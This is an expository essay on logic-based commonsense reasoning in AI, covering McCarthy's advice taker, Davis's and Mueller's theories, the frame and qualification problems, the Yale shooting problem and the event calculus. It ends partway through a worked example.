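# Commonsense Reasoning in AI: The Theories of Ernest Davis and Erik Mueller and Why They Stalled

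## What commonsense reasoning is, and the plan to write it down in logic

Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions about everyday situations from ordinary knowledge of how the world works. In *Commonsense Reasoning*, Erik Mueller gives the example of Lisa, who picks up a newspaper in the living room and walks into the kitchen. Anyone can tell that the newspaper is now in the kitchen, though nobody said so. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the late 1950s to give computers this ability. In one long line of work, people write everyday knowledge as sentences in formal logic, a precise artificial language, and a program draws conclusions from them by fixed rules. Two textbooks cover this work at length, Ernest Davis's *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge* (1990) and Mueller's *Commonsense Reasoning* (2006, second edition 2014).

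### What a reader supplies

*Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis 2017), a survey of the field, begins with a passage from a modern account of the theft of the Mona Lisa. On Sunday evening, 20 August 1911, the painting hung in its usual place in the Salon Carré of the Louvre, between a Correggio and a Titian. When the museum reopened on Tuesday morning, it was gone. Someone found the empty frame behind a radiator, a newspaper rushed out an extra edition, and the acting director and his curators speculated freely to reporters.

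The passage contains no statement that anyone stole the painting. The reader works that out, with the help of many facts too obvious to print:

- The painting left the wall at some moment between Sunday night and Tuesday morning.
- It is now somewhere outside the Louvre.
- Paintings cannot literally vanish, and they do not travel off walls by themselves, so "vanished" is a figure of speech and a person must have moved it.
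- The curators do not know where the painting is, and they hope to get it back.
- A museum can own a painting.

Without such facts, a program could not answer "What happened to the Mona Lisa?" Understanding simpler prose takes similar knowledge. In his 1990 book, Davis took two sentences from Beatrix Potter in which Peter Rabbit eats nothing, says he would like to go home, and drops half the onions. Five-year-olds follow these sentences easily, but Davis found that they involve concepts of quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans, needs and communication.

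Davis did not claim he could formalise the knowledge behind the Mona Lisa passage. In 2017 he judged that time was the only domain where representation was close to solved. Researchers had done considerable work on space, physics and everyday psychology, though much was still unknown, and very little on biology and social institutions.

### The seven-year-old's knowledge

Davis uses "commonsense knowledge" to mean roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows about time and space, physical objects and substances, plants and animals, people and their minds, and society at large. The child he has in mind is an urban, middle-class English speaker in a rich country in this century, and he knowingly ignores how the content would vary elsewhere. He leaves out whatever schools teach explicitly. He also largely leaves out specialised knowledge (a king beats a jack), conventions (Americans drive on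 the right) and the meanings of particular words. He keeps general knowledge about these things, such as that people play cards for fun, drive cars to get somewhere, and use language to communicate.

In *Automating Common Sense*, the opening chapter of his 1990 textbook, Davis defined common sense slightly differently, as what "every schoolchild" knows together with the methods for making obvious inferences from it. He set aside how children acquire this knowledge, reasoning that people hold it fairly stably once they have it. He also conceded that his theories were the work of people with a Western, scientific education, and that their sharp division between the physical and the psychological would have looked unnatural in many times and places.

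In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque define common sense as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in reaching practical goals. They think that defining it by the knowledge alone misses the main thing. They compare existing logical systems to calculators for facts, in which a user enters axioms and reads off conclusions, but only the user has a purpose for which the conclusions matter. Davis's definition does omit when a person falls back on common sense and how the right piece of it comes to mind. But it has the practical merit that a researcher can check a theory of containers or of time against what a child knows without first building an agent that has goals and a history.

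### Axioms, models and entailment

The basic machinery of logic is small enough to show on three sentences about the painting as it hung on that Sunday evening:

1. In(monaLisa, salonCarre)
2. In(salonCarre, louvre)
3. ∀x ∀y ∀z (In(x, y) ∧ In(y, z) → In(x, z))

The third reads "for all x, y and z, if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z". All three are written in a formal language, a set of symbols with exact rules for combining them into sentences. The logic fixes the meaning of some symbols: ∀ means "for all", ∃ "there exists", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", and → "if … then". The person writing the theory chooses the other symbols, here three names and the predicate In, and decides what they stand for. This logic, with its names, predicates, functions and quantifiers, is first-order logic, and Davis and Mueller do most of their work in it. Davis compares the logic to a programming language and writing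 a theory to writing a program.

An axiom is a sentence the writer takes as given, and all three sentences here are axioms. A theory is a set of axioms about some domain, together with everything that follows from them.

Logicians define "follows" precisely using models, in a sense unrelated to AI models. A model of a theory consists of a set of objects, an object from that set for each name, and a relation for each predicate, chosen so that every axiom is true. For example, take a painting, a room and a museum, and let In relate the painting to the room, the room to the museum, and the painting to the museum. This is a model because all three axioms are true. Removing the pair of painting and museum would make axiom 3 false. The painting is in the museum in every model of the three axioms, so they entail In(monaLisa, louvre). In general, a set of axioms entails a sentence when the sentence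 is true in every model of the axioms.

The same axioms also have much stranger models. In one, the objects are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, standing for the painting, the room and the museum, and In means "less than". This is allowed because a program does not use the meanings of the English words in its symbols. In another model, every object is in every object. The axioms therefore do not entail that the Louvre is not inside the Mona Lisa, even though any child knows it isn't. The writer has to add a fourth axiom, ∀x ∀y (In(x, y) → ¬In(y, x)): if x is in y, then y is not in x. Much of the work of writing commonsense theories is finding gaps like this one.

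Ambiguity causes as much trouble as omission. Davis points out that "in" expresses four different relations in "soup in a bowl", "Boise in Idaho", "a crack in a bowl" and "a reflection in a mirror". A careful theory needs a separate symbol for each relation, and preferably a geometric definition.

A theorem prover is a program that searches for entailed conclusions. In first-order logic generally, it will eventually confirm any conclusion that follows, though nobody can compute in advance how long that will take. If a conclusion does not follow, the program may run forever. But the containment axioms have no function symbols and put every "for all" at the front, and for such theories a program can always finish with the right answer.

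In *Automating Common Sense*, Davis argues for using logic, even though a diagram or a database is much simpler, because logic can express partial knowledge. He describes a family tree stored as a graph, with people as nodes and lines for parenthood and marriage. The graph answers questions about aunts and grandfathers quickly, but it cannot record that Sarah is married either to Martin or to Jimmy. Logic can express this in one short sentence with an "or". Most of what people know in daily life is incomplete in this way. Someone who turns on the stove knows that the water in the kettle will boil soon, but not how soon, or how much water there is.

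### Conclusions that have to be withdrawn

First-order logic, unlike everyday reasoning, is monotonic, meaning that if a conclusion follows from a set of axioms, it still follows after one adds any further axioms. A new axiom can rule out some of a theory's models but can never add new ones, so a sentence true in all the old models is true in all those that remain.

People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, and they withdraw the conclusion if they then hear that Tweety is a penguin. This is difficult to express in logic. Suppose a theory has the axioms that all birds fly, that penguins are birds, that penguins do not fly, and that Tweety is a penguin. These axioms contradict each other, so they have no model. With no model in which a sentence could be false, they entail every sentence, including that the Louvre is inside the Mona Lisa. Davis and Marcus describe the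 usual remedy in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which is to make flying a default property of birds that robins inherit and penguins override.

Reasoning of this kind is non-monotonic, meaning that new information may force us to withdraw earlier conclusions. Researchers have built several logics to capture it, including default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980. Its rules have the form "if A is known and B cannot be proved false, infer C". Such a rule lets us infer that Tweety the bird flies as long as nothing proves that Tweety cannot. Once the axioms include that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins cannot fly, the rule no longer applies. The frame problem, which is how to state concisely what an action does not change, also calls for defaults.

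Non-monotonic reasoning is one part of plausible inference, which covers any conclusion that is reasonable on the evidence but not guaranteed. Davis lists fourteen forms of plausible inference and finds no established theory of how they relate. Someone who learns that Pierre lives in Paris infers that he probably speaks French, and someone who sees puddles all over the street infers that it rained. People who have never heard that they have a younger brother assume they don't, because they would have heard about him.

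The main conclusion of the Mona Lisa passage, that the painting was stolen, does not follow deductively from the facts either. A curator might have taken the painting to be cleaned and told nobody. Davis recognized this problem early, calling much of commonsense reasoning "inescapably non-deductive" in *Automating Common Sense*, but he still concentrated on deduction because it was the only type of inference that anyone fully understood.

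### McCarthy's advice taker

The plan to write everyday knowledge as logical sentences began with *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper that the American computer scientist John McCarthy gave at a symposium in Teddington, England, in late 1958 and that later writers usually date to 1959. McCarthy observed that programmers instruct machines mostly with commands, but people instruct one another mostly by describing the situation and adding a few words about what they want. Descriptions have the advantage that their order matters little and the listener can combine them with what he already knows. McCarthy also held that a program can learn something only if someone could have told it the same thing, so a language for telling programs things had to come first.

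He therefore proposed the advice taker, a program he had not yet written. It would store sentences in a formal language, and a person could improve it just by giving it more of them. By his definition, a program has common sense if it can work out, without help, a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

His worked example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The premises are that the desk and the car are at home, the home and the airport are in the same county, the home is walkable, and the county is drivable. Other premises are that a person can walk between two places in a walkable area, and can drive between two places in a drivable area if the car is at the starting point. The program should use these premises, the goal want(at(I, airport)), and a few general rules linking wants to actions to deduce do(go(desk,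 car, walking)), and then carry out that action.

The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He asked how a machine that held millions of facts would pick out the few that mattered to this problem. He also couldn't see how the conclusion followed by sound deduction, since a taxi might be cheaper, the man might cancel his flight, and the premises left out time. He estimated that a sound version of the argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex.

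McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but maintained that the conceptual difficulties already appeared at this small scale and that solving them would make the complexity easy to add. Neither man had a running program to support his view, so the exchange settled nothing. In Bar-Hillel's taxi example, as in the penguin example, a new fact should overturn a conclusion already drawn, and McCarthy's 1958 logic had no way to handle this.

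### Davis and Mueller

Ernest Davis studied mathematics at MIT and received his doctorate in computer science from Yale in 1984. He has taught at New York University since 1983, according to his curriculum vitae, and became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Erik Mueller studied at MIT and the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2010 he joined the IBM group behind Watson, the program that beat human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He left IBM in 2015. In *An Interview With Erik Mueller, Co-Creator of Watson*, from early 2016, he said that story understanding was "as far from being solved today as it ever was". He later led teams building AI assistants at the bank Capital One, according to FST's *Erik Mueller*, an undated speaker profile.

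The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* lists Davis's and Mueller's textbooks as the book-length treatments of the subject, but the two had different aims for a theory. Davis wanted to find out what everyday knowledge consists of. He collects examples of obvious inferences in one domain, works out what knowledge they need, and designs a language whose terms have exact definitions. He sets each theory in a microworld, a restricted and idealised domain that contains only the things and relations of interest. He discusses algorithms only occasionally.

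One of Davis's smallest microworlds contains only people, their sex, parenthood and marriage, and he uses it to solve an old riddle. A man with no brothers or sisters points at someone and says "that man's father is my father's son". The definitions of brother and sister, and the axiom that everyone is male or female, imply that any child of the speaker's parent is his brother, his sister or himself. He has no siblings, so his father's son is himself, and the man he is pointing at is his son. Most people reach the answer without noticing that they used the definitions, which is why Davis writes them down.

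Mueller wanted descriptions detailed enough for a machine to carry out the reasoning. He uses one formalism throughout, the event calculus, a logic of action in which events start and stop properties along a single timeline. His companion site offers programs that run it, including a reasoner that passes event calculus problems to SAT solvers, which search for true and false values that make every formula in a set true. *New to the Second Edition* lists three added chapters, on a faster way of computing with the event calculus, on reasoning from unstructured text in the manner of Watson, and on gathering commonsense knowledge from crowds and from text. By 2014, then, Mueller no longer expected experts to write all the axioms by hand.

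### What a logical theory claims

A researcher who publishes axioms about containers, for example, may be making any of several claims, and evidence that refutes one may not affect another. Davis distinguishes three claims of different strength.

The strongest claim, which is about how a program runs, is that a system can do a substantial part of intelligent work by applying a general theorem prover to a store of logical sentences. Under this claim, a program that reads about the Mona Lisa would contain a sentence like In(monaLisa, salonCarre) and would prove that the painting is in the Louvre.

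A weaker claim is that the program would share the theory's concepts but not necessarily its logic. It would have some symbol or data structure corresponding to In, but it might combine these symbols or structures by non-logical means, such as analogy or a network of probabilities. The theory would then be valuable for identifying which concepts matter.

On the weakest claim, the theory describes only what a reasoner must know, not how it stores or uses that knowledge. Davis illustrates this "knowledge level" with differential equations. The derivative can be defined rigorously from axioms about the real numbers, but a program that solves differential equations numerically contains almost none of those axioms. The mathematical theory still guides the programmer and explains why the program works. A neural network that answered every question about containers correctly would refute the strongest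 claim as an account of that network, but would not count against the weakest.

Davis's claims in 1990 were modest. *Automating Common Sense* lists six ways a theory might help a programmer, from feeding its axioms straight into a theorem prover to finding bugs in a finished program, but Davis added that theorem provers were too weak to work efficiently on theories as complex as his. Mueller's tools put the most direct of these uses into practice, at least for small stories, because their solver works directly on an encoding of the axioms.

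McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three ways in which a theory's language can suit its subject, including metaphysical and epistemic adequacy, and Davis adopts their terms. A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. McCarthy and Hayes's example is a description of the whole world as one quantum-mechanical wave function. Such a description may be true, but nobody could use it to record that the kettle will boil soon. A representation is epistemically adequate if it can express, in practice, the facts a person or machine has. Davis aims for this standard in his treatment of partial knowledge.

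Heuristic adequacy also requires that the language be able to express the reasoning someone goes through in solving a problem, including which facts to look up first and which lines of thought to drop. McCarthy had wanted this of the advice taker, whose search rules were to be sentences in the same language as its facts. Bar-Hillel's question about picking out the relevant facts was about those rules. Davis's textbook has few algorithms and mostly leaves such rules aside.

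## Stating what an action changes and what it leaves alone

Bar-Hillel had complained that the premises of McCarthy's airport example left out time. McCarthy and Hayes added time in 1969 with the situation calculus, a logic of action. A situation is an instant of time. A fluent is a property whose value can change from one situation to another, such as On(A, B), which is true while block A sits on block B. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if someone performs action a in situation s. Each possible action has its own result, so time branches forward from s, and a plan is a path along the branches to a situation where the goal holds.

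As soon as McCarthy and Hayes used this calculus, they had to write down what each action leaves alone as well as what it changes. Davis and Mueller both inherited this difficulty.

### One action in the blocks world

The blocks world, a standard microworld in the early years of the situation calculus, contains a table and some cubical blocks of equal size. Its only action, PutOn(x, y), moves block x from the top of its stack onto y, which is the table or another block. Holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s, and Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in s. The sign ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", and each axiom applies to all values of its variables. Adapted slightly from the version that Davis gives in his survey, the axioms are:

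1. Poss(PutOn(x, y), s) ↔ x ≠ table ∧ x ≠ y ∧ Holds(Clear(x), s) ∧ Holds(Clear(y), s)
2. Poss(PutOn(x, y), s) → Holds(On(x, y), Result(PutOn(x, y), s))
3. Poss(PutOn(x, y), s) ∧ Holds(On(x, z), s) ∧ z ≠ y → ¬Holds(On(x, z), Result(PutOn(x, y), s))
4. Poss(PutOn(x, y), s) ∧ z ≠ x → (Holds(On(z, w), Result(PutOn(x, y), s)) ↔ Holds(On(z, w), s))

Axiom 1, the precondition axiom, requires both x and y to be clear, meaning nothing is on top of them (the table always counts as clear). By axioms 2 and 3, the effect axioms, x is on y after the move and no longer on whatever it sat on before. By axiom 4, a frame axiom, every block other than x stays where it was.

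Suppose A is on B, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have C on B. The obvious plan is to put A on the table and then put C on B. Without axiom 4, a program cannot prove that this plan works, because the other axioms allow B to move onto C while A is moving to the table. C would then no longer be clear, so the second step would be impossible.

### What the frame axioms cost

McCarthy and Hayes noticed the frame problem, and gave it that name, while trying to prove that a person who looks up a phone number and dials it will get into conversation. They had to add a premise that he still has the telephone after consulting the phone book.

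The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two actions. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Axioms for the effects of painting and moving imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, since moving might have changed its colour. The theory also needs two frame axioms, one stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and one stating that painting it doesn't change its position. A theory may need a frame axiom for nearly every pair of an action and a fluent, so 100 actions and 1,000 fluents could require almost 100,000 axioms.

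Some frame axioms also need conditions. In lecture slides on the frame problem, Brachman and Levesque (2005) give an axiom under which an unbroken object x stays unbroken when someone drops y, provided that x is a different object from y or is not fragile.

The second problem Davis describes is the length of proofs. When a program predicts the outcome of several actions, much of its proof consists of carrying unchanged facts from each situation to the next. Planning backwards from a goal has a related problem. A goal can be true now because it was true a moment ago and nothing has disturbed it, so a program can keep stepping back through earlier moments without getting any closer to making the goal true.

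Jerry Fodor and other philosophers used the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how a robot with a vast number of beliefs could decide which ones to reconsider after it acts. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update the position of the cup and of any spoon in it, but it should not have to check the date and the room temperature. A concise set of axioms for what persists does not answer this question, which is close to Bar-Hillel's question about finding the relevant facts.

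### Persistence by default, and the gun that unloads itself

People assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them, so an economical theory would state that assumption once. McCarthy proposed a single axiom for all actions and fluents:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s))

Here Ab(f, a, s) means that f is abnormal with respect to performing a in s. If f is true in s and not abnormal in this way, it is still true after a. To use this axiom, a program must be able to conclude that most things are not abnormal. For this McCarthy used circumscription, which assumes that a predicate holds only where the axioms require it to. Ordinarily, a conclusion follows from the axioms if it is true in all their models. When Ab is circumscribed, the conclusion only has to be true in the models without unnecessary abnormalities.

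Loosely, circumscription keeps the models with the fewest abnormal changes. Strictly, as Lifschitz explains in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, it compares sets of abnormalities and does not count their members. It keeps a model if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of that model's.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the idea on a very small story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at him. There are two effect axioms. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun kills Fred, which is an abnormal change in his being alive. Waiting has no effect axiom at all. The circumscribed theory should entail that Fred dies, but two models survive:

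| Situation | Expected model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| The one abnormality | Fred stops being alive at the shot | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so circumscription keeps both models. Preferring the model with fewer abnormalities would not help, since each has exactly one. A program can therefore conclude only that Fred dies or the gun becomes unloaded, not that he dies.

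The second model is possible because when the conclusion of a logical implication is false, its condition must be false too. If shooting a loaded gun always leaves Fred dead, and Fred is alive after the shot, then the gun cannot have been loaded. A program that first applies the persistence axiom to Fred being alive can therefore conclude that the gun was unloaded. People do not reason this way about the future, because they know that nothing in the story could have unloaded the gun.

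Hanks and McDermott found the same result in default logic and in McDermott's own non-monotonic logic. They concluded, too strongly, that these logics were "inherently incapable of representing this kind of default reasoning". Lifschitz points out that their default-logic version assumed by default that nothing was abnormal, and did not use the rule Reiter had proposed for the frame problem: if a property holds now, and it is consistent to assume that it will hold after the action, one may infer that it will. Researchers later made Reiter's rule work by writing effects as one-way rules, so that a program can infer from the gun being loaded that Fred dies, but cannot infer from Fred surviving that the gun was unloaded. Programs called answer set solvers now compute with rules of this kind.

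Circumscription could also be repaired. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Baker removed the unwanted model in 1989 by changing which symbols circumscription may reinterpret while it minimises abnormality. Other researchers instead minimised uncaused changes, which rules out the unloading directly. The dispute produced many test stories, such as the Stolen Car and the Walking Turkey, and critics later accused the field of fixating on a few examples.

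### One axiom per fluent

Another group of researchers avoided defaults. They observed that effect axioms usually have a standard form, which makes it possible to collect everything that affects a given fluent and then assert that nothing else does. In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room, Bob is outside, and Bob enters. The only effect axiom is that anyone who enters is in the room afterwards. Two further axioms rule out any other change: anyone who was outside and is now inside entered, and nobody who was inside is now outside. It follows that Alice is still there. Together, the three axioms are equivalent to the statement that a person is in the room afterwards if and only if that person entered or was already there.

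Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, used this form for a solution that his subtitle calls "a simple solution (sometimes)". It gives each fluent one successor state axiom. The fluent is true after a possible action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the shooting story, two axioms are enough:

- Holds(Loaded, Result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ Holds(Loaded, s)
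- Holds(Alive, Result(a, s)) ↔ Holds(Alive, s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Holds(Loaded, s))

After loading, the gun is loaded because the action was load. After waiting, it is still loaded because it was loaded before. The person then shoots with a loaded gun, so Fred is not alive. The second model is not a model of the new theory because the gun is loaded before the wait and unloaded after it, which violates the axiom for Loaded. The new theory therefore entails, in ordinary first-order logic, that Fred dies.

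The same form replaces axioms 2, 3 and 4 of the blocks world:

Holds(On(x, y), Result(a, s)) ↔ a = PutOn(x, y) ∨ (Holds(On(x, y), s) ∧ ¬∃z (a = PutOn(x, z)))

One successor state axiom states that block x is on y after a possible action if the action put it there, or if it was there before and the action did not move it. The theory also needs axioms stating that differently named actions are different, since otherwise "wait" might be another name for "shoot". Apart from these, a domain with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents needs 1,000 successor state axioms and 100 precondition axioms, instead of up to 100,000 frame axioms.

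The saving from Reiter's method depends on listing every cause of a change. If someone adds an action "unload", they have to rewrite the axiom for Loaded, which is now false, whereas a theory with a persistence default needs only one more effect axiom. With Reiter's method, the person who maintains the theory therefore does the non-monotonic part of the work.

This is good enough for the narrow technical problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "more-or-less solved". Davis agrees for theories with a regular structure, but adds that people still have to write the frame axioms by hand when the effects do not fit the standard form. They also have to choose the fluents, with no systematic account of how to choose them well.

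### Indirect effects

When a person walks into a room, the shirt they are wearing moves too. The ramification problem is how to represent such indirect effects without listing them under every action. A theorist would like to write one general law, such as "a worn shirt is wherever its wearer is," and derive these effects from it.

General laws of this kind conflict with persistence. Fangzhen Lin's example is a suitcase with two locks, which is open if and only if both locks are open. The left lock is already open, and someone opens the right one. The suitcase should open, but a program that minimises change may instead infer that the suitcase stays shut and the left lock closes. Both outcomes obey the law and involve one change besides the right lock opening, so minimising change can't choose between them, as in the shooting problem.

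The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic and AI works through a harder case, involving a car. If the ignition is on and the battery is not dead, the engine runs. This law is logically equivalent to another: if the ignition is on and the engine is not running, the battery is dead. A mechanic needs the second version to explain why a car failed to start. But a program that uses it for prediction may conclude that turning the key will kill a good battery, because it assumes by default that an engine that was off stays off.

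Researchers have dealt with this by adding causation to the logic, so that the ignition and battery can cause the engine to run but a silent engine cannot cause the battery to die. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz designed one language in which a law works in only one direction. It predicts correctly when given only the first version of the car law, but adding the second version, which is also true, brings back the wrong prediction. The theorist must therefore know the direction of causation in each law. Indirect effects are even harder to handle when combined with continuous change or with theories of what people know.

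### The potato in the tailpipe

Axiom 1 can list every condition for a person to move a block because nothing else can go wrong in the blocks world. Nobody can write a complete list for a real action. To start a car, in Davis's example, you must be in the driver's seat, be able to reach the pedals and have the key. The car needs fuel and a working battery, and there must be no chewing gum in the ignition or potato in the tailpipe. Even with a long list, a program would have to establish that each condition held before it could predict that the car would start. These difficulties are called the qualification problem.

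The natural solution is another default, that an action succeeds unless there is a known reason why it should not. An author can then add the potato later without rewriting anything. But defaults can conflict. On one computer, pressing the "a" key types the letter a, but pressing it while holding down the Alt key moves the cursor to the start of the sentence. If both rules are defaults, Reiter's logic allows either outcome when someone presses the two keys together, because it does not give priority to the more specific rule. Logics with priorities among defaults give the right answer, but they are considerably more complicated.

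Much less work exists on what happens when an action fails. In one standard treatment, a person can perform an action even when its preconditions fail, but its effects are not guaranteed. Someone without a million dollars could therefore still perform the action of spending it. Richmond Thomason notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people draw finer distinctions. Someone in Sydney cannot even try to board a plane in London, but anyone can try to withdraw more money than their account holds and expect a refusal. Planning requires this distinction because failed attempts also have consequences.

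### Where the theory of action works

Davis and Marcus give five conditions under which the representation of action, along with prediction and planning, is largely understood:

- Events are atomic. One occurs at a time, and a reasoner need consider only the state of the world before and after it.
- Every change in the world is the result of an event.
- Events are deterministic, so the state beforehand and the description of the event fix the state afterwards.
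- There is a single actor, and any other events come from the external environment.
- Knowledge is perfect. The reasoner knows, or can calculate, the whole relevant starting state and all the outside events.

The blocks world and the shooting story meet all five conditions, but the theft of the Mona Lisa does not, since a reader has no complete description of the museum that night and nobody reports what the thief did. Researchers know a good deal about relaxing the conditions, for example to allow continuous change, simultaneous events, chance or several agents, but each change has a drawback. If a person with two hands builds two towers at once, one move can begin in the middle of another, and the Result function cannot conveniently express this. Drew McDermott's 1982 logic records when each event starts and ends and handles the two-handed case easily. But it has more axioms, and they are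 more complicated, and Davis thinks it is much harder to use for automated planning. For stories, where the order of events may be unknown, Davis and Marcus prefer the event calculus that Mueller uses.

They regard the relation between an action and the smaller actions it includes as largely unsolved. Cooking dinner for a partner's parents includes making pasta, which includes chopping a zucchini, which includes lowering a knife through it. A cook who slices off a finger may also fail to impress the parents. A person sees the connection at once, but the standard theories offer no general way to infer how a slip of the knife affects the parents' opinion.

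Reasoning about time came closest to being solved because ordering events is usually a matter of comparing numbers. If Mozart was born before Beethoven and died at a younger age, adding the two inequalities shows that he died first. In 1983 James Allen showed that any two intervals of time stand in exactly one of thirteen relations. One interval can come before another, meet it, overlap it, start it, finish it or fall during it. Each of these six relations has an inverse, and the thirteenth is equality. A 13-by-13 table gives the possible relations between a first and a third interval, based on how each relates to a second. The Battle of Trenton fell during the Revolutionary War, which ended before the Civil War began, and Gettysburg fell during the Civil War, so Trenton came before Gettysburg. If the intervals have definite endpoints, each step compares endpoints. Extracting times from ordinary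 prose was much harder. Davis and Marcus reported in 2015 that programs could not yet date events in news stories with high accuracy, partly because writers leave many temporal relations for readers to infer.

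## Mueller's event calculus approach to understanding stories

Mueller was mainly interested in stories, for which Davis and Marcus prefer the event calculus. He wanted a program that could answer questions about a story that the text doesn't answer. McCarthy had described this task in a 1976 memo about a newspaper report in which two robbers pushed a furniture salesman down an elevator shaft. McCarthy wanted a program to work out who had the money at the end and whether the salesman wanted to be crushed. When Mueller returned to the memo in 1999, no program could do this.

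After trying a very different design, Mueller was proposing by 2003 to write the knowledge for every domain, from doors and staircases to moods, in one formalism. A general-purpose solver would do all the reasoning.

### ThoughtTreasure

As a doctoral student in the 1980s, Mueller wrote DAYDREAMER, a program that modelled daydreaming by generating imaginary episodes. His main project of the 1990s, ThoughtTreasure, was far larger. It contained about 100,000 pieces of common sense linked to 55,000 English and French words and phrases, according to Mueller (2003), *ThoughtTreasure*. It had 80,000 lines of code, according to Mueller's slides, *ThoughtTreasure, the hard common sense problem, and applications of common sense*.

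ThoughtTreasure represented each kind of knowledge differently. It used grids to represent where objects were in a room, and finite automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them, to represent what was going on in a character's mind. As the program read a story, it built a series of snapshots of the physical world and of each character's mental state. A separate piece of code, which Mueller called an understanding agent, kept each part of the snapshot up to date, and the agents had to interact to settle on each update. Mueller explained in *Story understanding through multi-representation model construction* (2003) that the agents were hard to write, maintain and extend because so many interactions were possible.

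In the new design, a person writes axioms and a solver builds the models. Mueller preferred building models to searching for proofs because a programmer can inspect a model for mistakes and a program can read the answer to a question directly from it. He also chose to start with a detailed understanding of very few stories and hoped to extend it to more. The alternative was to start with programs that extracted a few facts from many news reports, which were already common, and gradually deepen their understanding.

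### Events on a single timeline

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986 as a set of rules for a logic programming language. Murray Shanahan and Rob Miller later rewrote it in classical logic, and Mueller, in *Event Calculus Reasoning Through Satisfiability* (2004), gave the discrete version that his programs use. In this version the timepoints are numbered. These are the main predicates:

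| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Happens(e, t) | Event e occurs at timepoint t |
| HoldsAt(f, t) | Fluent f is true at t |
| Initiates(e, f, t) | If e occurs at t, f is true afterwards |
| Terminates(e, f, t) | If e occurs at t, f is false afterwards |
| Releases(e, f, t) | If e occurs at t, f no longer persists by default afterwards |
| ReleasedAt(f, t) | At t, f does not persist by default |
| Trajectory(f1, t1, f2, t2) | If an event at t1 starts f1, then f2 is true t2 steps later, provided f1 has not stopped |

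Four axioms connect them:

- A. HoldsAt(f, t) ∧ ¬ReleasedAt(f, t+1) ∧ ¬∃e (Happens(e, t) ∧ Terminates(e, f, t)) → HoldsAt(f, t+1)
- B. ¬HoldsAt(f, t) ∧ ¬ReleasedAt(f, t+1) ∧ ¬∃e (Happens(e, t) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t)) → ¬HoldsAt(f, t+1)
- C. Happens(e, t) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t) → HoldsAt(f, t+1)
- D. Happens(e, t) ∧ Terminates(e, f, t) → ¬HoldsAt(f, t+1)

Under the persistence axioms, A and B, a true fluent stays true unless an event terminates it, and a false one stays false unless an event initiates it. Axioms C and D give the effects of events. Four similar axioms govern when fluents stop and resume persisting by default, and two more handle gradual change.

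Miller and Shanahan's persistence axioms involve a starting time, a finishing time and every time in between at which an event might interfere. With 20 timepoints, a program that writes out every case has up to 8,000 combinations of times. Mueller's axioms involve only each timepoint and the next, so the number of cases grows in proportion to the length of the story. He proved that the two versions are equivalent when timepoints are whole numbers.

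Gradual change needs Trajectory and its counterpart AntiTrajectory, which applies after an event stops a fluent. Davis illustrates both with a hot-air balloon that rises at speed V while its heater is on and falls at speed V while it is off:

- Terminates(TurnOffHeater(a, b), HeaterOn(b), t)
- HoldsAt(Height(b, h), t1) → Trajectory(HeaterOn(b), t1, Height(b, h + V·t2), t2)
- HoldsAt(Height(b, h), t1) → AntiTrajectory(HeaterOn(b), t1, Height(b, h − V·t2), t2)

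The table in Davis's survey contains two slips. The plus sign in the last axiom would make the balloon rise with the heater off, and TurnOffHeater terminates a fluent called HeaterOff, which would leave the heater on.

### Where is the newspaper?

Lisa is in the living room, picks up a newspaper there and walks into the kitchen. Six axioms cover most of what a reader needs to know:

1. Initiates(PickUp(p, o), Holding(p, o), t)
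2. Releases(PickUp(p, o), At(o, r), t)
3. Initiates(Walk(p, r1, r2), At(p, r2), t)
4. Terminates(Walk(p, r1, r2), At(p, r1), t)
5. HoldsAt(Holding(p, o), t) ∧ HoldsAt(At(p, r), t) → HoldsAt(At(o, r), t)
6. HoldsAt(At(x, r1), t) ∧ HoldsAt(At(x, r2), t) → r1 = r2

Under axiom 5, anything a person is holding is in the same room as that person, and under axiom 6, nothing is in two rooms at once. The theory also needs preconditions. A person can pick up an object only if it is in the same room and they are not already holding it, and can walk only from the room they are in to a different one.

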